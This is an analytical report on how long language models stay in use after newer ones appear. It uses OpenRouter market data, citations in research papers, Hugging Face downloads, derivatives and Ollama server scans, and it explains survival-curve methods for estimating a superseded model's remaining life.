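| Time since the start | Use remaining | Part of it from loyal customers | Time to halve at the current rate |
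|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% | 9 weeks |
| 6 months | 16% | 33% | 11 weeks |
| 1 year | 4% | 68% | 16 weeks |
| 2 years | 0.8% | 98% | 27 weeks |

The 4 percent left after a year happens to match the median frontier version in the OpenRouter data. The decline would look almost exponential for most of that year, and the slowing would become obvious only later. A mixture like this is therefore compatible with the measured curve, including its slight slowing at the end. But providers retire half of all versions by 16 months, so there is little time to observe a tail of loyal customers. The slowing would also be limited, because the halving time could never exceed 29 weeks unless some customers were even more loyal.

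*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of the movement to keep GPT-4o, argues that users gradually learn how a model tends to behave and develop settled ways of working with it. An equally capable new model doesn't immediately replace that familiarity. If this is common, each customer's chance of leaving would fall over time, as well as the group's average.

### Customers missing from the data

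Borri and colleagues estimate that OpenRouter handles only about 2 percent of the world's language-model tokens. Its data leave out people who use developers' own chat services and large companies that contract directly with developers. Zhang and colleagues expect these companies to switch models more slowly, because they have to test a new model in their own systems. The researchers expect use of older models in chat services to fall at least as fast as on OpenRouter, since the developer usually switches everyone to the new model on the day of release.

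There is some evidence that established companies switch models more slowly. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* (2026) found that GPT-4o was still the most common model in the March 2026 requests it examined, almost two years after the model's release. The requests came from more than 1,000 customers of Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems. On OpenRouter, GPT-4o had fallen below 1 percent of paid revenue within a year. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one measures requests and the other revenue, and Datadog may have combined several dated versions under one name. Even so, it would be risky to apply OpenRouter's twelve-week half-life to companies like these.

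Customers also keep using older versions on AI Ping, a service that directs requests to companies hosting open-weight models. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, found that customers in late 2025 were still sending substantial traffic to Qwen2.5-72B, although its developer had released newer Qwen models. They suggest that teams stay with a version because they have already tested it and adjusted their prompts to suit it. They also warn that one quarter of data isn't enough to estimate how fast customers replace old versions. That would require following the same customers from one release to the next.

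## How long models stay in use in published research

OpenRouter's records go back only to 2024, but research papers show which models scientists were using as early as 2019. Most of those models have open weights, so no provider could switch them off, and researchers who stopped using one did so by choice.

Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, traced 62 language models through 108,514 papers that cite them. Many papers cite a model only as background, so she had GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, read each citing sentence in context and judge whether the authors had used the cited model to produce their results. Using it for help with writing didn't count. Of the 108,514 papers, 22,504 met this test.

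The classifier recognised only 57.6 percent of the sentences that describe real use. This lowers the counts but shouldn't distort their rise and fall much if it misses about the same fraction every year. Mistaking background citations for use is more serious, because they are far more common. The classifier made this mistake 6 percent of the time, and Trišović adjusted the counts for it.

### A rise, a peak and a decline

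A model's time-to-peak is its age in the year when the most papers adopt it. Trišović defines a model's lifespan as the unbroken period around the peak in which yearly adoption stays at half the peak or more. A model that peaks at 100 papers a year and stays at 50 or more for three years has a lifespan of three years, even if 40 papers a year keep using it for another decade.

Trišović fitted a parabola to each model's yearly counts and calculated both measures from the curve. Adoption rose, peaked and declined for 57 models, was still rising for three, and had no clear peak for four. (These add up to 64 because her sample size varies slightly between analyses.) For each later year of release, time-to-peak was 27 percent shorter and lifespan was 23 percent shorter. Models released in 2023 had lifespans about 3.8 years shorter than 2019 models of the same size.

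A model's release year predicted its lifespan far better than any other characteristic. Release year and size together explained 92 percent of the variation in lifespan, and adding architecture, type of training, API access and kind of developer barely improved the prediction. Among models released in the same year, those with ten times as many parameters lasted only about 0.2 years longer. The study provides little evidence on whether openness matters, because only two of the 49 models in its main comparison of lifespans were closed.

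### How much of the shortening is real

Models released in 2019 had seven years of data, but those released in 2023 had only three, so no 2023 model could show a peak after four years. The table's last column shows how much adoption changed between a model's second and third calendar years, as a fraction of peak adoption, calculated from Trišović's fitted curves.

| Released | Years of data | Age at peak | Approximate date of peak | Change from second to third year |
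|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7 | 4.0 years | start of 2023 | +0.21 |
| 2020 | 6 | 3.4 years | mid-2023 | +0.24 |
| 2021 | 5 | 2.9 years | late 2023 | +0.25 |
| 2022 | 4 | 2.0 years | start of 2024 | +0.01 |
| 2023 | 3 | 1.5 years | mid-2024 | −0.42 |

In every row, the peak comes between 50 and 58 percent of the way through the available data. The number of years of data falls by about 19 percent with each later release year, which could explain much of the trend in time-to-peak.

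The last column avoids this problem by comparing models at the same age. Adoption of the 2019, 2020 and 2021 models was still rising by similar amounts in their third year. It was flat for the 2022 models and fell steeply for the 2023 models. The shortening seems to be real, but it seems to have happened suddenly rather than at a steady 23 percent a year. Some of the drop for the 2023 models may come from papers published in late 2025 that were not yet in the database when Trišović took her data in February 2026.

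Models released over four years all peaked within about a year and a half of each other, soon after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. A wave of stronger models may have displaced everything older at about the same time, leaving later releases less time to reach a peak. If so, lifespans need not keep shrinking. Trišović leaves the cause open.

Trišović's checks settle some of these doubts. Leaving out the 2023 models reduces the yearly fall in time-to-peak from 27 to 23.5 percent, and leaving out the 2022 models as well reduces it to 18 percent. Trišović argues that an effect produced by short records would have fallen towards zero. But the remaining models have seven, six or five years of data, so the record gets about 15 percent shorter with each release year, which could account for most of the 18 percent too.

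Excluding the three models whose use was still rising removes some long lives, but three models are too few to have created the trend. For recent models, the parabola is a bigger worry than the exclusion. If 0, 90 and 100 papers adopted a model in its first three years, the fitted curve would peak at 2.1 years, and the model would count as past its peak even though its use had risen every year.

Annual counts also make the timing less precise. With monthly counts, the peak for all models together comes at 38 months instead of 43, but Trišović doesn't report using monthly counts to test the fall in time-to-peak. Counting successive versions such as GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 as one model changes the results very little, so replacement within a family doesn't explain them. Model size doesn't explain them either, since controlling for it makes the fall in time-to-peak slightly steeper.

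Trišović also varied the threshold that defines lifespan from 30 to 70 percent of the peak, and the yearly fall stayed between 22 and 23 percent. This check settles nothing, because a parabola guarantees the result. If the curve has height P at its peak and curvature b, the time it spends above a fraction θ of the peak is

lifespan = 2 × √((1 − θ) × P/b)

Lowering θ from 0.5 to 0.3 multiplies every model's lifespan by 1.18, so it can't change the percentage difference between old and new models. A parabola also falls as quickly as it rises, so the fitted curves can't show a long, slow decline even where one exists.

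### Old models that keep their users

Some old models have declined very slowly. For 26 models released before 2022, Trišović compared adoption in 2025 with each model's best year. The highest scores were:

| Model | Released | Adoption in 2025 relative to peak |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa Large | 2019 | 79% |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 78% |
| DeBERTa | 2021 | 72% |
| CodeT5 Base | 2021 | 67% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 2019 | 66% |

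Nine of the 26 models were still above half their peak, so by the half-peak definition their lifespans had not ended. GPT-2 was six years old, and OpenAI had since released several better models. BERT, the 2018 Google model that RoBERTa and DeBERTa are based on, is not in the sample.

These are counts of papers, and the number of papers that use AI models has grown quickly. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) describes the growth as nearly exponential. A model's count can therefore stay steady while its share of papers falls, as it can on OpenRouter.

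In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) used a language model to list the models run in each of 74,029 papers on language processing. At the field's three main conferences, the share of papers using BERT and similar models fell from 82 percent in 2023 to 59 percent in 2024, 44 percent in 2025 and 31 percent in 2026. But the conferences published twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2023, so the number using these models rose slightly between those years, from about 1,990 to 2,180.

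The share fell by 25 to 30 percent each year, with no sign of the slowing that a Lindy effect would produce. At this rate it halves in a little over two years, compared with 12 weeks for a frontier version on OpenRouter. The comparison is rough because the papers' figure covers a whole class of models, and a single version would probably lose share faster.

### Papers that depend on retired models

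When a provider retires a hosted model, nobody can rerun the experiments that used it. Dong and colleagues found 20,575 papers that had used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By 24 June 2026, providers had deprecated at least one model version used in 71.6 percent of these papers and had shut down at least one in 34.3 percent. (Deprecated versions include those shut down.) In 1,348 papers, every closed model used had been shut down.

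The 34.3 percent figure is already out of date. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* listed GPT-4, the closed model that appears in the most papers, for shutdown on 23 October. Every other version that Dong and colleagues list as deprecated in June has a shutdown date of 11 December 2026 or earlier. If providers keep to those dates, the share of papers that used a shut-down version will reach about 72 percent by then.

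Only 14 percent of the closed-model mentions include an exact version. For a mention without one, such as "GPT-4", Dong and colleagues use the retirement date of the model family, which may be wrong for the version the researchers ran. They excluded vaguer names such as "ChatGPT", so the true number of affected papers could well be higher.

Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, examined 8,931 mentions of models in the abstracts of 5,242 biomedical papers. In 41.6 percent of the mentions, the model had been retired before the paper came out or was due to be retired within two years of publication. The median time from publication to retirement was 538 days, or about 18 months. GPT-4o had no retirement date in their data, but its remaining API versions are now due to be retired in January 2027, which could raise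 the 41.6 percent figure to as much as 56 percent.

### Publication delay

In 256 of the biomedical mentions, the paper was published after the model was retired. This was true of 57 of the 172 papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 43 of the 101 that used Gemini 1.5 Pro and 32 of the 63 that used GPT-3. Publication dates alone would suggest that researchers were still running these models, even though the models had stopped working.

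Most of these papers probably describe experiments done before the retirement. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 published evaluations of language models and found that the newest model in each was a median of 474 days old at publication. For journal articles with a known submission date, the model was a median of 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript, and publication took another 137 days. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 28 October 2025, so a study submitted that day would typically have appeared in mid-March 2026.

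Publication delays vary from paper to paper, which stretches the adoption curve and makes the decline look slower than it was. In Gabashvili's data, 25 of 545 journal articles took more than a year from submission to publication. If every paper took equally long to appear, the curve would move later without changing its width, so the measured time-to-peak would be too long but the lifespan would be right.

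Publication dates are usually the only dates available. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, found that 18.4 percent of the evaluation papers whose full text they could read state when the model was run. For the rest, they estimated the date, and the median paper then seemed to have tested a model 10.5 points behind the best available on a capability index. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and used a model with a score on that index, the gap was 3.5 points. The difference suggests that estimated dates make models look more outdated than they were when researchers ran them, although researchers who report dates may also be more careful in other ways.

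Researchers also choose old models. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) found that the average age of the newest model named in a medical paper rose from about 4 months in early 2023 to 18 months in mid-2026. Of the randomised trials that named a model, 62 percent tested a model family that its developer no longer updated, compared with 16 percent of preprints. Among studies of families still being updated, the models used in trials were no older than those in other studies. Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters more than the slowness of trials.

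That conclusion is less secure than it looks, because comparing only studies of current families removes many of the slow trials and leaves just 22. A two-year trial that began with GPT-3.5 in 2023, for example, would count as a study of a discontinued family even if GPT-3.5 was a reasonable choice at the start. Gabashvili's figures do show that journals cause only part of the delay. Of the articles published after a model's successor came out, 81 percent were also submitted to the journal after it came out.

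### Old and new models in one forecast

If newer models have shorter lives, combining them with older ones can create a Lindy effect in the same way as Ord's mixture of isotopes. Suppose that models released in 2019 have a constant hazard and a median life of 4 years. If lives shorten by 23 percent a year, models released in 2023 have a median of 4 × 0.77⁴ = 1.4 years. Combining equal numbers of each gives:

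| Models | Median remaining life at release | Median remaining life at age 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Released in 2019 | 4.0 years | 4.0 years |
| Released in 2023 | 1.4 years | 1.4 years |
| Both together | 2.3 years | 2.9 years |

Remaining life rises with age in the combined group only because most of the models still in use after three years date from 2019. Using the combined figure for a three-year-old model from 2023 would overestimate its remaining life by a factor of two.

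Using only recent models whose use has ended produces the opposite error, as with the lists of closed Google products. A forecaster can avoid both errors by comparing models from different years at the same age and treating those still in use as censored. Extending the 23 percent trend to future releases would be riskier. Trišović's sample contains no model released after 2023, and if a single wave of new models caused most of the shortening, the next generation may last about as long as the 2023 models.

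## How long open-weight models keep being downloaded and run

No provider can set an end date for an open-weight model, so estimates of how long one stays in use have to rely on indirect evidence from downloads, derivatives and internet scans, each of which is incomplete.

Download counts suggest that open-weight models stay in use for a very long time. Hugging Face analysed its own traffic from January to August 2026 and found that thirteen of the 25 most downloaded models dated from 2022 and none from 2026, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). Users and their software downloaded one small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, 1.55 billion times in those seven months. Friedman, in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, found the same model at the top of a snapshot from 9 July 2026, with 255.4 million downloads, or 9.1 percent of the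 total for the 3,000 most popular models. The snapshot probably covers one month, because Hugging Face displays counts for the past 30 days. Its figure is consistent with the seven-month total, which averages 221 million downloads a month.

There are good reasons to doubt that downloads mean use, although a post on Hugging Face about the site's 50 most downloaded accounts assumes they do. If they did, open-weight models would last far longer than hosted ones.

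### Why downloads overstate use

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) explains that a download is any request for a model's files, and many of these requests come from programs. An automated test may fetch the same model many times a day, and a server may fetch it again whenever it restarts. Coding agents now fetch models from Hugging Face too. AI World adds that some people download a model repeatedly to make it look popular.

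Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, tried to remove this noise. They used Hugging Face's internal logs of weekly downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted each user at most once a day for each model and excluded models with fewer than 200 total downloads, which left 851,000 models with a combined 2.2 billion downloads over five years. The raw count for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 alone reached 70 percent of that figure in seven months of 2026. Traffic has grown since 2025, but most of the difference probably comes from repeated requests.

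Longpre and colleagues thought even the cleaned count included too many downloads of models from before 2023. They blame outdated software that keeps loading old models without using them. Their example is vLLM, a program for running language models, which automatically downloads a small Meta model called OPT-125M as part of its tests. Counting each user only once a day doesn't solve this, because a test that runs every morning still adds 365 downloads a year.

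But one example isn't enough to tell how much of the old models' traffic reflects no real use. A search engine that reloads its model every night is also automated, and its users depend on that model. In the logs, its downloads look the same as those of a test whose results nobody reads.

### The one-year filter

For most of their results, Longpre and colleagues count only downloads made within a year of a model's creation. They argue that better or more efficient models usually appear well within that time, so later downloads are weak evidence of real popularity.

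The filter suits their main purpose, which is to compare the market shares of developers and countries, but it removes the later downloads that a study of old models needs. If one model gets 100 downloads a month for a year and then none, while another gets 100 a month for five years, the filter counts 1,200 downloads for each and makes both appear to fall out of use after twelve months. The argument for the filter also assumes that people move on when something better appears, which a study of superseded models has to test.

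The filter also depends on creation dates, which Hugging Face did not record before 2022. Google released the standard version of BERT in 2018 and Hugging Face has distributed it since 2019, so a one-year filter should exclude nearly all of its downloads recorded since June 2020. Yet BERT ranks second in the filtered list for the whole period, with 2.9 percent of downloads, probably because the site gives it a creation date of March 2022 and the filter therefore treats it as new until March 2023. Some of the thirteen leading models that "date from 2022" are probably older too.

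Longpre and colleagues have published their weekly data, and their online dashboard shows the rankings with and without the filter. A researcher could use the unfiltered series to follow each model's downloads by age, although it still includes the automated traffic.

### Why downloads also understate use

One download can serve many users for a long time. Lambert and Brand point out that a company may download a model once, copy it to its own machines and never contact Hugging Face again. Cloud services keep their own copies, and some people get models from other sites, such as ModelScope. AI World notes that users of LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer, need to download a model only once.

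If new copies arrive at a steady rate, the number running at any time is

copies running = new copies per month × average months each copy runs

As with the unsupported routers, download totals can't provide a survival curve unless somebody also measures how long the copies last. A million downloads a month would keep about 33,000 copies in existence if test programs deleted each one after a day, but would eventually keep 24 million in use if each was downloaded by someone who ran it for two years.

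### Search tools and language models

Models with under a billion parameters account for 83 percent of all downloads ever made from Hugging Face, and models with over 100 billion account for 1 percent. Most of the small models are not chatbots. All-MiniLM-L6-v2, for example, is an embedding model, which turns a sentence into a list of numbers so a computer can find sentences with similar meanings. BERT and its relatives often do similar work or sort texts into categories.

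Switching embedding models means reprocessing every stored document, which gives companies a particular reason to keep the model they have. A company that uses one for search runs all its documents through the model and stores the resulting numbers. Each new query has to go through the same model because numbers from different models can't be compared. Reprocessing takes more computing as the collection grows, so a model would become harder to replace the longer it is used, as a real Lindy effect requires. However, no one seems to have measured whether companies actually become less likely to switch over time.

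A chatbot's owner doesn't have this problem, so its lifespan could be much shorter. Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 language models and leave out embedding models and image generators. Their totals for some superseded models and their successors, up to 23 May 2026, are:

| Model | Released | Total downloads | Average per month since release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (Meta) | July 2023 | 31.2 million | 0.9 million |
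| Mistral 7B v0.2, instruct | December 2023 | 58.7 million | 2.0 million |
| Mistral 7B v0.3, instruct | May 2024 | 31.3 million | 1.3 million |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | April 2024 | 42.0 million | 1.7 million |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | July 2024 | 152.4 million | 6.9 million |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruct (Alibaba) | September 2024 | 133.8 million | 6.6 million |
| Qwen3 8B | April 2025 | 63.0 million | 4.9 million |

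Mistral 7B v0.2 has had nearly twice as many downloads as the version that replaced it. But the table gives cumulative totals, so it doesn't show when the downloads happened. Most of the v0.2 downloads could date from early 2024.

Total downloads of all Llama models rose from 323.7 million in September 2025 to 476.0 million in March 2026. That is between 22 and 25 million a month, compared with an average of about 15 million over the preceding 22 months. Meta had released few new models in the meantime, so interest in old ones seems to have grown. However, Lambert and Brand removed unusual spikes from the data up to July 2025 and left them in the later data, so the increase may come partly from this change of method.

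Use of Llama on OpenRouter moved in the opposite direction, falling from 37.4 percent of the tokens that open models processed there in January 2025 to zero by August. OpenRouter supplied figures only for each month's ten most used open models, so zero means that no Llama model was among them. Llama is an exception to Lambert and Brand's statement that measures of use are strongly correlated with downloads. People who run their own copies may be slower to switch than OpenRouter's customers, or most of the downloads may be automatic.

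### New models from old ones

A new derivative of an old model is better evidence of interest than a download, because someone has usually chosen the model and done some work on it. Lambert and Brand count derivatives with more than five downloads and exclude those that only repackage the original for use on personal computers.

Meta's share of new derivatives peaked at 44 percent in August 2024. It then halved about every four months, falling to around 10 percent by about May 2025. It stayed near 10 percent until early 2026, by which time the earlier rate of decline would have taken it to 2 percent. A Lindy effect would produce this pattern of a fast fall followed by a long plateau.

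Llama is only one family of models, though, and its share covers every version, including those of April 2025. Mistral's share didn't level off in the same way. Its models accounted for 57 percent of new derivatives in December 2023, but by February 2026 the models of all European developers together accounted for 4 percent.

*The ATOM Report* also gives enough dated figures to track downloads of one version, DeepSeek OCR, which reads text from images. It received 4.3 million downloads in its first 30 days, 5.1 million in the next 30 and 3.4 million in the 30 after that. Over the following three months it averaged 2.9 million every 30 days. Downloads were at first falling at a rate that would halve them in seven weeks, but the decline slowed to a rate that would take eight months. Repeated automatic downloads could produce the same pattern, because they continue after people who were only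 curious stop downloading the model.

### A growth curve with a term for longevity

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, tried to predict how many fine-tuned models people would make from a given base model. They borrowed an equation that other researchers had developed for citations of scientific papers. The number of fine-tuned models after t months is

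c(t) = m × (e^(λ × Φ(x)) − 1), where x = (ln t − μ)/σ

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 as x increases. Bhandari and colleagues set m to 1, and the other three parameters differ between models. Fitness, λ, determines the final total, which is e^λ − 1. Immediacy, μ, determines how soon adoption comes, and longevity, σ, determines how spread out it is over time.

Differentiating the equation gives the number of new fine-tuned models per month:

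c′(t) = λ × (c + m) × φ(x)/(σt)

Here φ is the bell curve that corresponds to Φ. The factor c + m makes popular models attract more work, while φ(x)/(σt) makes interest fade. When σ is large, φ(x) changes slowly and interest fades roughly as 1/t, as the hazard does in a Pareto distribution. Because a slowing decline is built into the equation, a good fit would be weak evidence that real models behave this way. Trišović's parabolas have the opposite limitation, since their shape rules out a slowing decline.

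The equation often fits poorly. Bhandari and colleagues report values for the 50 models with the most fine-tuned versions. They say the equation failed to fit ten of these, including six Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models. Another ten have a λ above 30,000, which implies a final total with more than ten thousand digits. Even a more typical result is impossible. The instruct variant of Mistral 7B v0.2 has a λ of 16.2, which implies that people would eventually make 10.7 million fine-tuned versions of it. Hugging Face hosted about 3 million public models of all kinds in late 2026.

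The same method badly overestimated downloads of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025. From 20 days of data, Bhandari and colleagues expected it to reach 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days. By May 2026, sixteen months after its release, Lambert and Brand put the total at 24.8 million, about a fiftieth of the forecast. Twenty days of rapid growth are almost no help in predicting how long a model will stay in use, because interest in it hasn't yet begun to fade.

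### Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its copies

An open-weight model can also stay in use after its original download page is gone. The AI company Runway published the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022 and deleted its copy from Hugging Face in August 2024. Better image generators were available by then, including the larger Stable Diffusion XL, so people could have stopped using the model after the deletion.

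Instead, other accounts uploaded the model again. Two of these copies appear in Longpre and colleagues' ranking of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. One received 2.4 percent of downloads of such models, second to DeepSeek-R1 at 2.8 percent. The other, labelled as an archive, received 1.1 percent. Together they were downloaded more than DeepSeek-R1, although the weights were almost three years old by the end of the period. These figures count each user at most once a day. Some of the downloads presumably came from existing users who needed a new source, so the figures don't show that the model was gaining users.

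The one-year filter also failed to exclude this model from 2022, because the copies had new pages. The data cover only models that were public at the time of collection, so Runway's deleted page and its download history are missing. A survival curve based on pages would show one model ending after 22 months and two others starting around the same time, while a curve based on weights would show a single model still in use after 34 months.

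Small derivative files called adapters help keep image generators in use. Many users add them to teach a model a particular character or artistic style. Longpre and colleagues describe thousands of people making adapters for Stable Diffusion and forming communities around collections of them. An adapter generally works only with the design it was made for, so a user who switches to a different generator has to give up their collection or find replacements. These collections grow over time, as stores of embedded documents do.

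Language models persist through copies too. By mid-2026, people had made 28,531 conversions of Qwen models into GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. Alibaba's Qwen team had published only 54 of these, so more than 99 percent would remain if Alibaba deleted all its pages. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's count of 151,448 Qwen derivatives of all kinds, with 180 to 210 more each day. 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face报告* (2026) reports that the total had passed 170,000 by the time of Hugging Face's autumn report, so the pace had hardly changed.

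That steady growth doesn't show that any one version lasts, because Alibaba keeps releasing new Qwen models for people to adapt. But it means downloads of an original can fall while its weights stay in wide use under other names. Longpre and colleagues sometimes account for this by crediting a derivative's downloads to the model it came from. Their one-year filter then has the opposite fault, because it counts a derivative made in 2025 from a 2023 model as recent, even if nearly all its weights are two years old.

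### Machines that answer

Scans avoid some of these problems because they look for models on working machines. The survey by SentinelLABS and Censys, which The Hacker News (2026) reported in January, covered most of 2025. By default, Ollama answers only requests from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. The scanners searched for machines opened this way and recorded which models each one offered.

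Llama models were the most common, followed by the families labelled Qwen2 and Gemma 2. The order was the same whether SentinelLABS counted machines, observations or days online. Google had replaced Gemma 2 with Gemma 3 in March 2025, and Alibaba released Qwen3 that April, so superseded families remained among the most common through much of the scan. The labels are too broad to identify versions, because "Llama" covers several generations and Ollama also applies it to some other developers' models with the same design.

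Owners also seem to add new models without deleting old ones. The average number of models on a machine rose from three in March to four by the last months of the year. SentinelLABS found that machines on home and telecom networks held more models than other machines but were less often running one. A model on such a machine may have gone unused for months, but anyone who can reach the machine may still be able to start it.

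A separate snapshot gives a rough idea of how long machines stay visible. Censys' *Ollama Drama* found 21,100 machines on a single day in about September 2025, compared with 175,108 over the whole 293-day survey. If that day was typical, the average machine was visible for

21,100 × 293 / 175,108 = 35 days

The true average is longer, because some machines were already online when the survey began and others stayed online after it ended. The distribution is also very uneven. SentinelLABS made 7.23 million observations, an average of 41 per machine. The last column shows the distribution expected with that average if every machine had the same constant chance of disappearing after each observation.

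| Times observed | Actual share of machines | Share with a constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 36% | 2% |
| 2 to 100 | 51% | 89% |
| More than 100 | 13% | 9% |

More than a third of the machines were observed only once. Of the rest, a fifth were observed more than 100 times, which implies an average loss of only 1.6 percent per observation. The chance of disappearing must have fallen steeply after the first observation, and it seems to have kept falling. If it had stayed constant from then on, machines seen more than 100 times would have accounted for about half of the observations of machines seen at least twice, but they accounted for 77 percent.

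The hazard falls much more clearly here than in the records of Google's products or hosted models. The likely cause is a mixture of short-lived and long-lived machines, as with Ord's isotopes. Some people open a machine to the internet for an afternoon's experiment, while others run a permanent service. SentinelLABS identified about 5,000 capable machines that were online 87 percent of the time. A machine that has been visible for months probably belongs to the permanent group.

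Some of the effect may come from how scans track machines. Internet providers often change the addresses of home computers, so a scan that identifies machines by address would count one long-lived computer as several short-lived ones. SentinelLABS placed 56 percent of the machines on networks that include home internet providers. A machine also disappears from the scan when its owner closes it to outside connections, even if the model keeps running.

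More importantly, the table describes machines, and a machine can outlast the models on it. If an owner replaces Llama 3 with Qwen3 on a permanent server, the scan still records the same machine. SentinelLABS doesn't report how long particular versions stayed installed or running. The falling hazard therefore supports a Lindy effect for self-hosted servers, but for model versions it shows only that some run on servers that could last.

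To measure how long each version stays in use, researchers would have to check the same machines repeatedly and record the exact model and whether it was running. Such a study could distinguish owners who upgrade from those who disappear, as Wang and colleagues did for tool servers. It would still miss private machines, which may well be the majority.

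## Estimating the remaining life of a superseded model

Nobody has followed individual open-weight versions on private machines, so a forecaster has to estimate their remaining life from partial records. The work has seven steps:

1. Choose what to count and which event ends its life.
2. Choose comparable models.
3. Include the ones that are still in use.
4. Draw the survival curve.
5. Fit several smooth curves to the earlier part of the record and compare them on the later part.
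6. Give a range as well as a median.
7. If the provider has announced a retirement date, use that instead.

### Choosing what to count

An estimate of remaining life can cover a version or a deployment, which is one person's or company's installation of one version. A customer who rents a hosted model needs to know when the provider will retire that version. Someone estimating harm needs to know how long deployments last, because a version can lose nine tenths of its deployments and still count as in use.

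The end point must also be chosen carefully. Trišović's half-peak rule allows fair comparisons between popular and obscure models, but a forecaster can't apply it to a model whose use is still rising, because the model's peak isn't known yet. A fixed floor, such as 10,000 downloads a month, avoids that problem but favours popular models.

A forecaster also needs a rule for withdrawals that a provider later reverses. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, restricts hazard rates to things that leave service permanently. Things that can return to service need a different measure, the rate at which failures recur. To draw a survival curve for models like GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew and then restored, the forecaster should decide in advance to count only the final withdrawal.

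Comparable models are ones that people use for similar work and access in the same way. On OpenRouter, frontier versions lose their share of programming within weeks but keep their share of translation, so a curve that combines the two describes neither use accurately. Combining groups with different failure rates can also produce a falling hazard. *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2007) describes Proschan's study of the times between failures on a group of aircraft. Each plane's failures fitted a constant rate, but the combined data showed a falling one (p = 0.007) because some planes failed more often than others.

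However, narrow groups contain fewer retirements. Only 12 of the 28 Claude versions released since early 2024 have been retired, so splitting them by size or price would leave too few retirements in each group to draw a useful curve.

### Building a fair record

A record of only retired models underestimates how long models last, as it did for Google's closed products. Adding the models still in use corrects this only if the record includes most retirements. *Data-driven Huntington's disease progression modelling and estimation of societal cost* used a database with a date of death for only about 5 percent of patients. The researchers expected to underestimate life expectancy if they used only those patients and to greatly overestimate it if they used everyone. So they capped the ages at death to make the average match a Norwegian registry's figure of 63.9 years.

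Open-weight deployments pose a similar problem, because owners don't announce when they delete a model. A forecaster could use an outside figure in the same way, such as a survey of companies that have replaced an open-weight model, but nobody seems to have published a suitable survey.

Starting from a list of models in use today causes the opposite error. Suppose developers release models at a steady rate, and half last 6 months and half last 30. The average life is 18 months. On any given day, though, 5 out of every 6 models in use are the long-lived kind, and the average life of the models in use is 26 months. Statisticians call this length-biased sampling, which *Pseudo‐Observation Approach for Length‐Biased Cox Proportional Hazards Model* defines as selection in proportion to duration.

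The remedy is to count each model only from the age at which the record began to follow it. If an archive starts in 2024 and includes a model from 2022, that model should enter the Kaplan–Meier count at age two, because similar models that ended at age one could not have appeared in the archive. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* warns that researchers sometimes overlook this correction, and that without it they credit each survivor with early years in which its death could not have been recorded. Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem in their study of market shares by using only versions whose arrival on OpenRouter they could observe.

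A third error is to confuse the effect of age with that of release year or calendar year. Suppose that every model had a monthly hazard of 2 percent in 2024, 4 percent in 2025 and 8 percent in 2026. A researcher who followed only models released at the start of 2024 would see the hazard double each year and conclude that it rises with age. Comparing models of different ages within 2026 would reveal the mistake, because all would have the same 8 percent hazard. But lifespans may also differ by release year, as they seem to for scientific papers, so the researcher also has to follow models from the same release year over time.

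Ord's method for forecasting from the finished curve is to start at the model's present age and move right until the curve has fallen to half its height there. The distance moved is the median remaining life. The curve for Claude versions is at 1.00 at 12 months and reaches one half just before 15 months, so a year-old Claude version has a median remaining life of just under three months, whereas the Lindy estimate would be 12 months.

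### Four curves

A Kaplan–Meier curve stops at the oldest model in the record. To forecast beyond that, or to smooth a short record, a forecaster has to assume a shape. Four are common:

| Curve | S(t) | Hazard as age increases |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | e^(−kt) | constant |
| Weibull | e^(−(t/η)^β) | falls if β < 1, constant if β = 1, rises if β > 1 |
| Log-normal | 1 − Φ((ln t − μ)/σ) | rises to a peak, then falls |
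| Pareto | (m/t)^α for t ≥ m | falls as 1/t |

The Weibull curve is named after the Swedish engineer Waloddi Weibull, who introduced it in a 1951 paper, according to IEEE's *Weibull distribution*. Its hazard at age t is (β/η) × (t/η)^(β−1), where β is the shape and η is the scale, so each doubling of age multiplies the hazard by 2^(β−1). NIST gives the example of car fuel pumps with a shape of 1.5, about 30 percent of which fail within five years. By the same formula, 48 percent of the remaining pumps fail in the next five years. With a shape of 0.5 and the same scale, 51 percent would fail in the first five years and 25 percent of the rest in the next five.

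A fitted shape clearly below 1 is therefore a sign of a broad Lindy effect. It doesn't support the Lindy estimate, because under a Weibull curve the remaining life of old survivors grows more slowly than their age. As Proschan's aircraft show, it also doesn't mean that any single deployment is becoming less likely to end as it ages.

### Telling the curves apart

The usual way to fit a curve is to choose the parameters that make the observed record most probable. For an exponential, this gives the rule used earlier, the number of endings divided by the total running time. For a Pareto curve, the total running time is replaced by a sum of logarithms:

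α = number of endings / sum of ln(age/m)

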